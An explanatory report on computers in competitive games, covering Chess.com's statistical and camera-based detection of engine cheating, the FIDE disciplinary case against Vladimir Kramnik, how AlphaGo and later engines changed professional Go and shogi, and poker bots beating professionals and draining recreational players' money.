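Another reader of Nickel's article asked why ICCF did not ban computers if draws were such a problem. Its rules committee discussed a separate rated division without engines in 2024–25, but the idea did not get majority support. The federation's congress then voted to state explicitly that every rated event must allow computers. SKSCR's *Hlavni zavery Kongresu ICCF 2025* (2025) explains that national federations can still ban computers in unrated events.

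Many people evidently want to play slow chess without engines, even though they cannot be sure that their online opponents follow the rules. Chess.com bans engines in its Daily Chess games, where players typically have a day or more for each move. Its annual Daily Chess championship had just over 7,000 players in 2018, and by 2023 it was popular enough that the site capped entries at 35,000. The ban may explain little of the difference in size, because Chess.com also has a huge existing audience and a modern website.

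## Online chess: finding players who secretly use engines

People who secretly copy an engine's moves look like any other opponent, unlike labelled bot accounts. Chess.com finds them mainly through statistics, and now closes well over 100,000 accounts in a typical month. Since September 2025, it has also used cameras to watch the players in most of its prize events.

### How statistics can reveal an engine

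The best-known method comes from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who is also an international master. An engine evaluates the possible moves in each position from a player's games. A statistical model, fitted to many games between people, then estimates how likely someone with that player's rating is to choose each move. Nearly everyone recaptures a queen, so matching the engine there is very weak evidence of cheating. A match is stronger evidence when the engine's top choice is a quiet move that few players of that strength would find.

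Adding up these probabilities gives the number of times an honest player should pick the engine's favourite move. The *z-score* measures how far the player's actual total is from that number:

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose a player faces 200 positions and has a 50% chance of matching the engine in each. The expected number of matches is 100, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If the player makes 125 matches, that is 25 more than expected, or about 3.5 standard deviations, so the z-score is about 3.5. An honest player would do that well roughly once in 4,000 attempts.

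How strongly this score suggests cheating depends on how many other performances the investigator checked. Titled Tuesday is a weekly Chess.com event for holders of chess titles such as grandmaster. More than 400 people play in each one, according to *Fair Play Update* (2025), a monthly Chess.com bulletin, so there are over 20,000 performances a year. If each performance contained 200 positions like those in the example, about five honest ones a year would reach the same score by luck.

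The method also depends on an accurate rating. A child who improves quickly may be much stronger than their rating, so their honest games can look suspicious.

Chess.com uses its own detection system, which *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* describes only in outline because cheaters would read the details too. The system combines more than 100 factors, including the strength of a player's moves and their behaviour on the site, and automatically closes an account if the combination is extremely improbable for an honest player. About 85% of closures are automatic. Staff examine less clear cases, and a panel of experienced titled players and analysts decides cases against titled players. Chess.com does not use its "accuracy" score, which rates how well someone played in a game, as evidence, because an honest player can score highly in a single game for many reasons.

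Chess.com keeps its detection method secret, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The company asked Natesh Pillai, a Harvard statistician, to check its algorithms in 2016, and US Chess endorsed the system in 2020 after its own statisticians reviewed it. Chess.com has also shown the system to dozens of strong players. The players whose praise it publishes had signed agreements not to reveal what they saw.

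### Why a good test still accuses honest players

When few players cheat, many of the flags from even a very accurate test can be wrong. Suppose that 5,000 of a site's 1,000,000 players cheat. A test that catches 99% of the cheats will flag 4,950 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 995,000 honest players, that adds 995 false positives, so about one flag in six is wrong.

The general formula is

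share of flags that are correct = c × s / (c × s + (1 − c) × f)

where c is the share of players who cheat, s is the share of cheats the test catches, and f is the share of honest players it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on how common cheating is. If only 0.1% of players cheated, the same test would flag 990 cheats and 999 honest people, so half its flags would be wrong.

Chess.com closed 152,000 accounts in January 2026, or 0.52% of active users, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2026). This implies about 29 million active users. To keep mistakes below 1% of those closures, the site would have to wrongly close fewer than about one in 19,000 honest accounts that month.

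Chess.com does not publish its false positive rate, which it describes as very small. It says it deliberately accepts some false positives because avoiding nearly all of them would let tens of thousands of cheaters keep cheating.

Appeal outcomes are the only public check on how often accounts are wrongly closed. From January to March 2025, Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts. It reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56. If one closure in six had been wrong, as in the example above, about 52,000 honest players would have lost their accounts.

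The small number of successful appeals is only weak evidence that Chess.com makes few mistakes. Chess.com judges the appeals itself, and players cannot easily rebut evidence they are not allowed to see. Some honest players probably open a new account or move to another site instead of appealing.

### What the monthly closures measure

Chess.com's closures have increased since early 2025.

| Period | Accounts closed | Titled players among them |
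|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025, monthly average | 105,000 | 11 |
| December 2025 | 136,000 | 11 |
| January 2026 | 152,000 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 130,000 | 18 |
| May 2026 | 163,856 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 148,623 | 18 |

The December figures come from Rozovsky (2026), in *Fair Play Update*, and the March figures come from a later *Fair Play Update* (2026). The May and June figures come from two of the site's newsletters, *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* (2026) and *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026).

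Growth in the number of players explains only part of the rise in account closures. TarjeiJS reported in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that the site was closing 0.3% of its monthly active users in mid-2025. By January 2026 the share was 0.52%. Cheating may have become more common, or Chess.com may have become better at catching it. The totals count accounts rather than people, so someone who comes back twice under new names and gets caught each time adds three closures. They also include some players who never used an engine, such as those who lost on purpose to lower their ratings.

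There is some evidence that detection has become faster. Kassa Korley, an adviser to the company's Fair Play team, reports in *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month* (2025) that the median closed account had played 52 games, down from 63 in December 2024. Nearly 40% of closed accounts were no more than two weeks old. The site has responded by checking new accounts more often, and has considered making newcomers play each other until they have a record of clean games. That would be a mild form of separation, but newcomers might wait longer for opponents.

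These figures also suggest roughly how often an honest player meets a cheat. In mid-2025, people played about 20 million games a day on the site, or 600 million a month. If 100,000 closed accounts had played an average of 52 games each, an honest player would have met one of them about once in 230 games. The true average is probably higher than this median, and the estimate leaves out uncaught cheats, but many of the closed accounts did not cheat from their first game. Even if the real rate were several times higher, most of the opponents who beat an honest player would be honest too.

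Players can report opponents they suspect, and a report almost always triggers an automatic check of some of the opponent's games. Chess.com says these reports lead to thousands of account closures a month, but that its own routine checks find the vast majority of cheats.

The site also gives back rating points that people lost to cheats. In June 2026 it refunded about 46 million points, or roughly 310 for each account it closed that month. These refunds are what Akerlof calls a guarantee. They work better in casual games, where a cheat takes only points, than in prize events, where a refund comes too late to change who played whom.

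### How many titled players cheat

Titled Tuesday has attracted more argument than any other online event, partly because its players compete for money and know each other. Chess.com has tried to estimate how many of them cheat without identifying the individual cheaters. Its analysts used a statistical model to count the players who did much better than expected, then compared that count with the number expected by chance. For example, if 50 honest players should pass some threshold by luck and 60 players pass it, about ten of them probably cheated.

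*Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, by TarjeiJS, gives estimates for the year to 19 March 2024. The estimated share of players who cheated was below 2% in almost every Titled Tuesday, though usually above zero. The site closed the accounts of 1.1% of the participants for cheating.

| Players over the year | Number | Share closed for cheating in Titled Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
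| Overperformed at least once | 674 | 3.6% |
| Never overperformed | 3,666 | 0.7% |

Players who had overperformed were about five times as likely to lose their accounts as those who had not. But more than 96% of the overperformers kept their accounts. Most of them had presumably just had a very good day, as somebody does every week in an event of this size.

The percentages amount to about 24 closures among the overperformers and 26 among everyone else. So about half the players Chess.com caught had not stood out by this measure, and the site must have relied on other evidence for them. An estimate based on unusually good results may miss such players, so the real rate of cheating could be somewhat higher.

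When Chess.com closed a titled player's account for cheating, it used to do so privately in most cases. In 2024 it announced in *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process* that it would publicly mark the account of any titled player who cheated in a prize event, or in casual games on a "second chance" account. Publicity should deter cheats who care about their reputation. It also makes a mistake much more harmful, because an honest professional could lose invitations and pupils as well as an account.

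### From statistics to cameras

Prize events gave Chess.com a reason to look for evidence that did not depend on probabilities. At first, staff put some players on camera over Zoom, and between games they often called in those who were doing unusually well. This could interrupt an honest player having the best tournament of their life, so the site began contacting overperformers days before an event instead.

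Zoom could not handle several hundred players separately, so players shared virtual rooms. One player's noise could distract another, and when staff had to ask someone to move a camera or show their room, they did so in front of a small audience. Most players in an event were also watched less closely than the few on camera.

In September 2025, Chess.com began requiring Proctor, its own monitoring program, in prize events. Players must install it on a Windows or Mac computer and set up two cameras, usually the computer's and a phone's. Anyone who cannot connect a second camera has to leave most of these events. Staff can watch both cameras, listen to the room, view the desktop and see which programs are running. They can also talk to a player privately and ask to see the whole room. Chess.com records the sound and video. A few competitions, including the very fast Bullet Brawl, remain exempt.

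*Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* (Korley, 2025) compares the period from June 2025 until Proctor became compulsory with the months that followed. In the later period, the site closed the accounts of half as many titled players for cheating in prize events. Seven of the prize-event closures came from competitions that did not use Proctor. The company found one case of engine use on Proctor, which happened before the program became compulsory.

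After that date, Chess.com closed six accounts for violations it saw through Proctor. Most involved someone playing under another person's name or getting advice from a friend nearby. The site had video evidence in all six cases, so it did not need statistics or expert opinion to decide them. Such evidence has an advantage over a purely statistical test, which can only show that honest play is very unlikely.

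The results come from the company that built the program, and closures could have fallen because people were cheating in ways the program did not detect. However, Korley also reports that the suspiciously strong performances that used to require long investigations had nearly vanished. If people had found new ways to use engines, some of those performances should have continued.

Some cheating may have moved to ordinary games, where nobody has to use Proctor. After the change, the site closed more titled players' accounts for cheating in ordinary games. Such cases made up all but a couple of the 16 titled closures in November 2025, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2025). Korley attributes the increase to staff having more time to review ordinary games. That is plausible, but closures would also rise if cheaters had moved from prize events to ordinary games.

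Players complained about lag, which matters when they have only a few minutes for the whole game, and about problems with VPNs, services that route an internet connection through another computer. Korley says the company has found solutions in most cases and thinks the inconvenience is worth it. The post does not mention complaints about privacy, although the program lets a company watch and record people in their homes. More than 400 people still played in each Titled Tuesday during Proctor's first month.

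This much surveillance is practical for a few hundred people competing for money. Chess.com could not reasonably ask 29 million users to set up two cameras for a five-minute game, so it still relies on statistics for almost everyone.

### The case against Vladimir Kramnik

Korley described paranoia about cheating as a threat to online prize events, separate from the cheating itself. This paranoia can also lead people to cheat. In a confession that Chess.com published anonymously, a titled player wrote, "I used Stockfish [a free engine], I was sure others were using it too."

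Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was the most prominent person to voice such suspicions. From September 2023, he published statistics about players whose online results he considered abnormal. He called Titled Tuesday "Cheating Tuesdays" and in May 2024 used that phrase in the heading of a list of twelve leading players. He often invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

On 3 July 2026, three members of FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission found that this campaign had broken the federation's rules. According to their decision, *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*, Kramnik said in his defence that he had accused nobody, that "Cheating Tuesdays" was a joke about the event in general, and that he had published his data because FIDE and Chess.com ignored his requests for an investigation.

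FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which deals with cheating, had asked Regan, the grandmaster David Smerdon and the ratings analyst Jeff Sonas to review Kramnik's claims. They also considered earlier work by Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistics professor. Much of the dispute concerned long winning streaks, especially those of the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The experts agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal human play. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the 50 top blitz players on Chess.com and found only ordinary statistical variation.

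Winning streaks are easy to misread. Someone who wins 90% of their games has about a 1 in 200 chance of winning a particular set of 50 in a row, but over 10,000 games they should have about five separate streaks of at least 50 wins. Strong players who spend years playing weaker opponents online will produce such streaks regularly, and anyone who searches their records will find them.

Kramnik replied that he studied "overperforming streaks", in which a player does better than expected from their rating, and not winning streaks. The experts could not test this fully because he had not disclosed his complete method and refused to answer the Fair Play Commission's questions, disputing its authority to investigate him. The ethics panel therefore decided that the experts' report did not definitively prove his system unreliable.

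This did not help him much, because the panel considered the quality of his statistics separately from his right to publish accusations. The majority reasoned that even if his analysis had justified a private inquiry, it did not justify naming people in public when FIDE had a confidential way to report suspicions. The panel also noted that the people who run other detection systems, including Regan's, do not use them to publish data about named individuals.

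All three members found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing to act as a role model. They found him guilty by majority of six other offences, including psychological abuse, unjustified accusations and failure to cooperate. They acquitted him by majority on three charges, including harming the reputation of others.

The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on five of the convictions. He thought Kramnik had meant to prompt investigations, and that publishing statistics did not in itself accuse anyone. He also argued that Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion, since other leading players had publicly raised concerns about online cheating, and the experts had seen too little of Kramnik's system to refute it.

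Arfa's last point has some merit, but it would require critics to disprove a method that its author had not fully disclosed. The majority expected the person who named suspects to have adequate evidence first. Arfa's view that there had been no accusations is also hard to reconcile with the bullying verdict, which he joined, because the panel, in explaining that verdict, cited "Cheating Tuesdays" as an explicit allegation of cheating. Another member, Alan Borda, would have convicted Kramnik on the three charges that the others rejected but cleared him of failing to cooperate.

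The decision also describes how suspicion affected the people who faced it. David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, told FIDE that he had suffered panic attacks, trouble sleeping and suicidal thoughts, and that his rapid rating had fallen by 68 points. Kramnik denied accusing Navara of cheating and said Navara had misunderstood one of his posts.

Kramnik had also repeatedly questioned the conduct of Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. In testimony that FIDE's management submitted, friends said the allegations had deeply distressed Naroditsky and left him preoccupied with proving his innocence. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. The Fair Play Commission's report mentioned his death as context, without implying a cause. Kramnik denies that his statements caused it.

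FIDE's management filed its complaint three weeks after the news of Naroditsky's death, although much of the conduct dated from 2023 and 2024. A majority of the panel took the delay as a sign that FIDE had not considered the matter urgent. Players whom Kramnik had named therefore spent a long time defending themselves in public. Accused players can't prove that they never used an engine, and because Chess.com keeps its methods secret, even a favourable verdict from the site is less reassuring to doubters.

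The panel banned Kramnik for two years from FIDE competitions and from roles such as coach or arbiter, but suspended the second year provided he commits no further offence during a three-year probation. He must also do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine, but the panel held that the rules do not allow both a ban and a fine for the same offence.

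Kramnik appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations (Алешин, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*, 2026). He also appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which set a hearing for 4 December 2026 (РИА Новости, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026). He is seeking about $675,000 in damages from FIDE in a separate civil claim in Lausanne, where the federation has its headquarters.

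## Go and shogi: professionals after AlphaGo

Go and shogi, the Japanese form of chess, both have full-time professionals, many of whom begin serious training as children. Programs overtook the best professionals between 2013 and 2017. Players are not allowed to use a program during a match, but they now study with one, and in Go their moves have become measurably better. It is less clear whether the programs also pushed people out of the profession, though Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, says they pushed him to retire in 2019.

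### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee in Seoul in March 2016. Lee admits in *8 years later*, a short memoir for Google, that he had expected to win easily.

AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of the second game, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from a young age to use that move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalling that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake.

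Lee kept playing for more than three years after the match. He submitted his retirement letter in November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career with 18 international and 32 domestic victories, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He told a Korean news agency that, now that AI had arrived, he would not be at the top even if he became number one "through frantic efforts" (CNN, 2019).

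Lee's later explanations were less about rank. In a 2024 New York Times interview, reprinted in The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said that losing to AI had in a sense meant his "entire world was collapsing". The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* summarised the same interview and added that he could no longer enjoy playing. In August 2026 he told 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생*, that he had learned Go as an art, which should have no correct answers, but that players now studied with what amounted to an answer sheet. He had wanted to advance the game's technique and inspire people, but he saw no way to do that while trying to understand and follow a machine.

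Banning programs from tournaments protects a player's rank among humans, and Lee could have kept competing for rank. But a ban doesn't help a player who wants to be a source of new ideas about the game.

AI may not have been Lee's only reason for retiring. Members of a Go forum discussed his retirement in the thread *Lee Sedol 9p retires* (2019) in March 2019, eight months before the November interview. In June 2020 he told a television programme only that AlphaGo had influenced his decision, according to The Asia Business Daily.

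Lee chose HanDol, a program developed by the Korean company NHN, as his last opponent. HanDol had beaten five leading Korean professionals in January 2019, and MyDaily reported that Lee would play three games against it that December. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) reports that he has since lectured, designed board games and appeared on television. His latest series, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, shows him trying manual jobs such as washing the windows of tall buildings.

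Lee Sedol retired because professional Go had lost its meaning for him. He jokes that he was the first person to lose a job to AI, although no tournament had given his place to a program. He also says he would accept the 2016 match against AlphaGo again.

### How the moves changed

Most professionals kept playing, so researchers can compare their moves from before and after AlphaGo. The longest comparison, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players learned most from AI there.

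They measured quality with KataGo, a free engine that is much stronger than any person. In each position, KataGo chose its own best move. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the professional had actually made. The quality score is

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the professional's move 49%, the professional scores 97.

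To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database, then subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first departs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first departs at move 20 scores 40. The scores should drift down over the decades, because each new game has more earlier games to match.

The quality of professional play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Its novelty had been declining slowly, as expected, but jumped at about the same time. The analysis accounts for differences between individual players, so weaker professionals leaving cannot fully explain the rise in quality.

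The link between new moves and better play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Before superhuman programs, the first move in a game to depart from known sequences was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these first new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which left the new moves only about 0.09 points worse. Each game has only one first new move, so these moves can directly account for only a small part of the overall improvement.

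Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved just by memorising the engine's moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves after the 20th also improved, even though 99% of games had departed from every earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better to opponents who had just deviated from the engine's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

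In another test, the researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the database and dated them just before superhuman programs arrived. The results hardly changed, though professionals' games would have looked much less novel if the players had mostly been copying openings that engines found first.

One limitation is that an engine rates the moves of people who have been learning from engines. A player who learns to choose the moves KataGo rates highest will score well even in positions where another move is just as good. KataGo is so much stronger than people that most of the measured improvement is probably real, but its exact size depends on which engine rates the moves.

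Professionals also play more complicated games than they used to. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They added a stone at a random point, had KataGo re-estimate who would control each part of the board, and repeated this many times to see which parts changed together. When many parts change together, a player cannot settle one fight without affecting others.

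This interdependence was highest in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its earlier level. But it began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so AlphaGo cannot fully explain the rise. Early programs that searched by playing out random games appeared at about that time, and players may have learned from them. Other changes in how professionals trained could also have contributed.

Cerioli and colleagues also cite research finding that players converged on fewer patterns after AI arrived, which fits Lee's complaint about the answer sheet. This convergence and the rise in novelty could both be true if players quickly abandoned old openings and then settled on a shared set of new ones. In that case, novelty should eventually fall again as the new openings become familiar.

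### Why the improvement came late

Professionals seem to have learned very little at first from watching AlphaGo win. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move, they calculated how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if the player had made the move chosen by Leela Zero, another strong engine. The average loss was about 3.5 percentage points.

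The study separates two events. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee, and professionals could see the moves it played but not how it evaluated the alternatives. In October 2017, Leela Zero became freely available. Players could enter any position, see the estimated winning chance after each move, and check how the program would answer a different move.

During the 19 months between these events, the professionals' average loss per move barely changed. It fell clearly after Leela Zero's release, with almost all of the improvement in the first 50 moves. Moves 51 to 140 showed no visible improvement, perhaps because middlegame positions vary too much for a lesson from one game to help in the next.

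Shin, Kim and Kim concluded that players learned by seeing the program's reasoning, not just its actions. The timing supports this, but professionals could also use the open programs every day on their own games, whereas AlphaGo had left a limited set of games to study. New habits also take time to form, so some of the improvement after October 2017 may have been a delayed effect of AlphaGo.

Players who could not use the programs during their military service did not improve. This is only weak evidence against a general upward trend, because soldiers presumably also had less time to study Go by any method.

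Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in a wider group, using 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in major games from 2015 to 2019. Before open programs became available, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%, mainly because players made fewer moves that were at least 10 points worse and their worst mistake in each game was less severe.

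Players could also use the strong programs they studied with at home to cheat. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an AI program against a leading player in a tournament with $175,000 in prizes. The organisers had moved the match online because of the pandemic. She confessed two months later. Shin, Kim and Kim found that her average loss over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that game, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. They already knew which game involved cheating, so this does not show how often the same test would wrongly flag an honest player who played unusually well.

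### Who gained most

Choi and colleagues found that younger professionals improved more than older ones. Players at every level benefited, but the less skilled gained more.

Lee, by contrast, said in a lecture in July 2026 that AI had widened the gap between players because the top professionals make better use of the programs, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026). Two months later, he said the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, was like that between heaven and earth (장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*).

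Both accounts could be right. Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019, when professionals had used open programs for only about two years, and the leading players may have widened their lead since. Weaker players also have more large mistakes to remove, so they can improve their average move more and still lose to the same people.

Professionals earn their living from results, and one player's win is another's loss. If everyone improves equally, nobody wins more often. If some improve less than others, they win less often. An older professional can therefore play better than ever and still fall in the rankings. This is a less dramatic reason to leave than Lee's, but it could affect many more people.

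### Did shogi professionals retire earlier?

The main difference between shogi and chess is that shogi players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, which makes the game more complicated for a computer. In 2007, a program lost to Akira Watanabe, who held one of the two most prestigious titles. In 2013, a program beat the professional Shin-ichi Sato. Professionals lost most of the games that followed, and in 2017 Amahiko Sato, who held the other leading title, Meijin, lost both of his games.

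Yamamura and Hayashi (2022), in *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity*, concluded that AI caused professionals to retire earlier. They inferred this from how players' chances of winning changed with age and did not analyse when anyone retired. Their proposed mechanism is plausible, because older players may struggle to keep up with how quickly standard moves now change. Watanabe said that a new standard move used to take about ten years to become established and now takes a day.

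The study divided 88,788 games from 1968 to 2019 into three periods: before information technology, after computer databases spread, and after programs began beating professionals. For each period, it estimated how the first player's chance of winning depended on both players' ages, controlling for their Elo ratings, ranks and several other factors. The estimates include terms for age and age squared, which allows the decline to slow down or speed up over a career.

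The paper then simulates a career from the age of 21, the average age at which players turn professional. Its method implies that, after x years, the chance of winning changes by

[(a₁x + a₂x²) − (b₁x + b₂x²)] / 2

where a₁ and a₂ are the effects of the first player's age and age squared, and b₁ and b₂ are those of the opponent's. The simulation includes only statistically significant terms. This matters for the last period, in which the estimated squared terms are about as large as before for the first player, but not significant. That period has far fewer games, so its estimates are less precise.

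Applying the formula to the published estimates shows how much depends on this choice.

| Period | Games | Effect of one more year of age, in percentage points | Fall over 30 years, significant terms only | Fall over 30 years, all age terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1989 | 33,212 | −0.8 | 18 points | 18 points |
| 1990–2012 | 43,077 | −1.0 | 28 points | 28 points |
| 2013–2019 | 12,499 | −1.1 | 30 points | 25 points |

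The decline is steepest in the AI period if the squared terms are left out, but less steep than in the previous period if they are included. Neither difference means much, because the published figures are rounded and the estimates are uncertain. Among players aged 45 or younger, the yearly effect is almost identical in all three periods, at −2.3, −2.2 and −2.2 points.

Holding Elo ratings constant also makes the results hard to interpret. A player whose results get worse with age loses rating points, so comparing players with equal ratings removes much of the decline the study is meant to measure.

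The paper reports that AI sped up the decline only among the most talented players, and it treats turning professional young as a sign of talent. However, its table labels the group that started at 20 or younger as having low ability, so it is unclear which group declined faster.

To become a shogi professional, a trainee has to finish first or second in the top league of the training school, which admits only four new professionals a year. According to Yamamura and Hayashi, the total number of professionals stays constant, so four also retire each year. If so, the average career cannot get shorter. With 160 professionals, for example, it would have to last 160/4 = 40 years, and if some players left earlier, others would have to stay longer.

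A constant number of professionals is also weak evidence about whether AI has made the career less attractive, because another trainee will take any place that becomes free. Discouragement would be easier to see among children deciding whether to apply. Yamamura and Hayashi put the number of candidates for the school's yearly entrance exam at 30 to 40, but a single figure can't show whether that number has changed.

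Their evidence that players split into two groups is somewhat better. The distribution of Elo ratings had two peaks in 2018–2019, but one over the preceding fifty years. They suggest that some players had learned to use AI well and others had not. However, they had no data on who used AI, and two years is a short period. Watanabe expected the opposite, because every player has access to the same programs.

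The study does not establish that AI shortened careers. Only seven of the 301 professionals active between 1968 and 2019 retired before age 45 because of poor results. The association forces players out only after several years of very low winning rates, so a player who had fallen behind by 2017 might still have been a professional when the data ended.

### Sponsors and audiences

In 1996, the shogi professional Shuji Sato said he could only pray that a program would never beat a professional, because demand for professionals would then disappear. Yamamura and Hayashi argue that AI instead made professional shogi more popular. Programs give viewers a running estimate of who is winning, so people who can't judge a position themselves can still follow a game. Professionals have also teamed up with programs in a tournament. These changes might reasonably attract larger audiences, but the paper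 gives no viewing or sponsorship figures to show that they did.

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits the publicity around AlphaGo's matches with creating much new interest in Go. Interest after a famous match can fade, and people who watch may never learn to play.

Companies have continued to pay for contests between people and machines. Lee's farewell games were named after a massage-chair brand, and the national broadcaster SBS planned to show all three live. In July 2026, a textbook publisher and a business newspaper marked ten years since AlphaGo with a match against KataGo (정, 2026, *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*). Shin Jin-seo resigned the first of three games after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). People do sometimes win such contests, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports one example.

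These events show that matches between a famous player and a machine still attract sponsors. But most professionals depend on ordinary tournaments between people, and a sponsor could get publicity from an anniversary match while spending less on those tournaments.

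## Online poker: bots in games played for money

Money lost to a hidden poker bot can be harder to give back than rating points lost to a hidden chess engine, because the bot's owner may have withdrawn it before anyone notices. Programs can beat leading professionals at the most popular form of poker, and people have been running bots on commercial sites for more than a decade. The sites have closed accounts, refunded some losses and banned software that gives advice during play. Bots probably drive some people away, but the public evidence does not show how many.

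### When programs overtook professionals

In Texas hold'em, the most popular kind of poker, players bet on hands made from their own two private cards and five shared cards. *Limit* hold'em fixes the size of each bet, while *no-limit* hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all the chips in front of them. Players measure the stakes in *big blinds*, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand, and often measure skill in big blinds won per 100 hands.

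In poker with only two players, a program can be unbeatable in the sense that it does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A *Nash equilibrium* strategy guarantees this if the players alternate seats and one player's gain is the other's loss. The program does not need to work out how the opponent plays, and it profits from the opponent's mistakes.

In 2015, Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, came very close to being unbeatable at two-player limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how it played against itself on a cluster of 200 computers for 68.5 days, shifting each time towards the actions that would have done better. An opponent who knew its final strategy and exploited every flaw would win only 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands on average. Even after playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70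 years, that opponent would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially" solved.

No-limit hold'em is a much larger game, because players can choose from many bet sizes. Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to professionals in 2015, and its developers scrapped it, according to Communications of the ACM. Their next program, Libratus, computed a rough plan for the whole game in advance and worked out the details during play. In January 2017 it played four top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. After 20 days it was ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

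Most poker tables seat more than two people, and at those tables a Nash equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that a player will avoid losing over the long run. Pluribus, a program developed by Brown and Sandholm, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Their paper *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes games in which one copy of the program played five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million.

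| Program | Game | Opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015–2017 | Two-player limit | Visitors to its website | 3,564,094 | 17.0 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Two-player no-limit | Four professionals | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 |

Many of Cepheus's opponents were weak. Against the best fifth of its regular visitors, it won 8.7 big blinds per 100 hands, still well above the 5 that a professional commonly hopes to win from a weaker player. Pluribus's margin is the least certain of the three because 10,000 hands is a short match by poker standards. The standard error was 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, so its true advantage could easily have been 50% smaller or larger.

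Computing the core of the poker program Pluribus's strategy would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. According to Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker*, the program would have won about $1,000 an hour if each chip had been worth a dollar. At that rate, it would have recovered the computing cost in about nine minutes. Brown and Sandholm withheld their code because people play poker for money, but by then other people's bots had been playing online for years.

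### Where the money goes

Poker players win money only from each other, and the site takes a fee, usually a small share of each pot (the *rake*), so the players as a group lose money. Professionals can make a living only if other players lose enough to cover both the professionals' winnings and the fee. Most of that money comes from recreational players, many of whom accept losing on average as the price of entertainment.

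At a hypothetical table with four recreational players and two professionals, the site collects 30 big blinds in fees over 100 hands, and each professional wins 5 after fees. The recreational players lose the combined 40, or 10 each. If they start with 100 big blinds, they last 1,000 hands on average, though luck will make some last much longer than others.

Now suppose two bots replace two of the recreational players. Per 100 hands, the bots win 5 big blinds each, and the professionals, who have fewer weak opponents, only break even. The two remaining recreational players must supply 30 big blinds for the site and 10 for the bots. Each loses 20 and lasts 500 hands.

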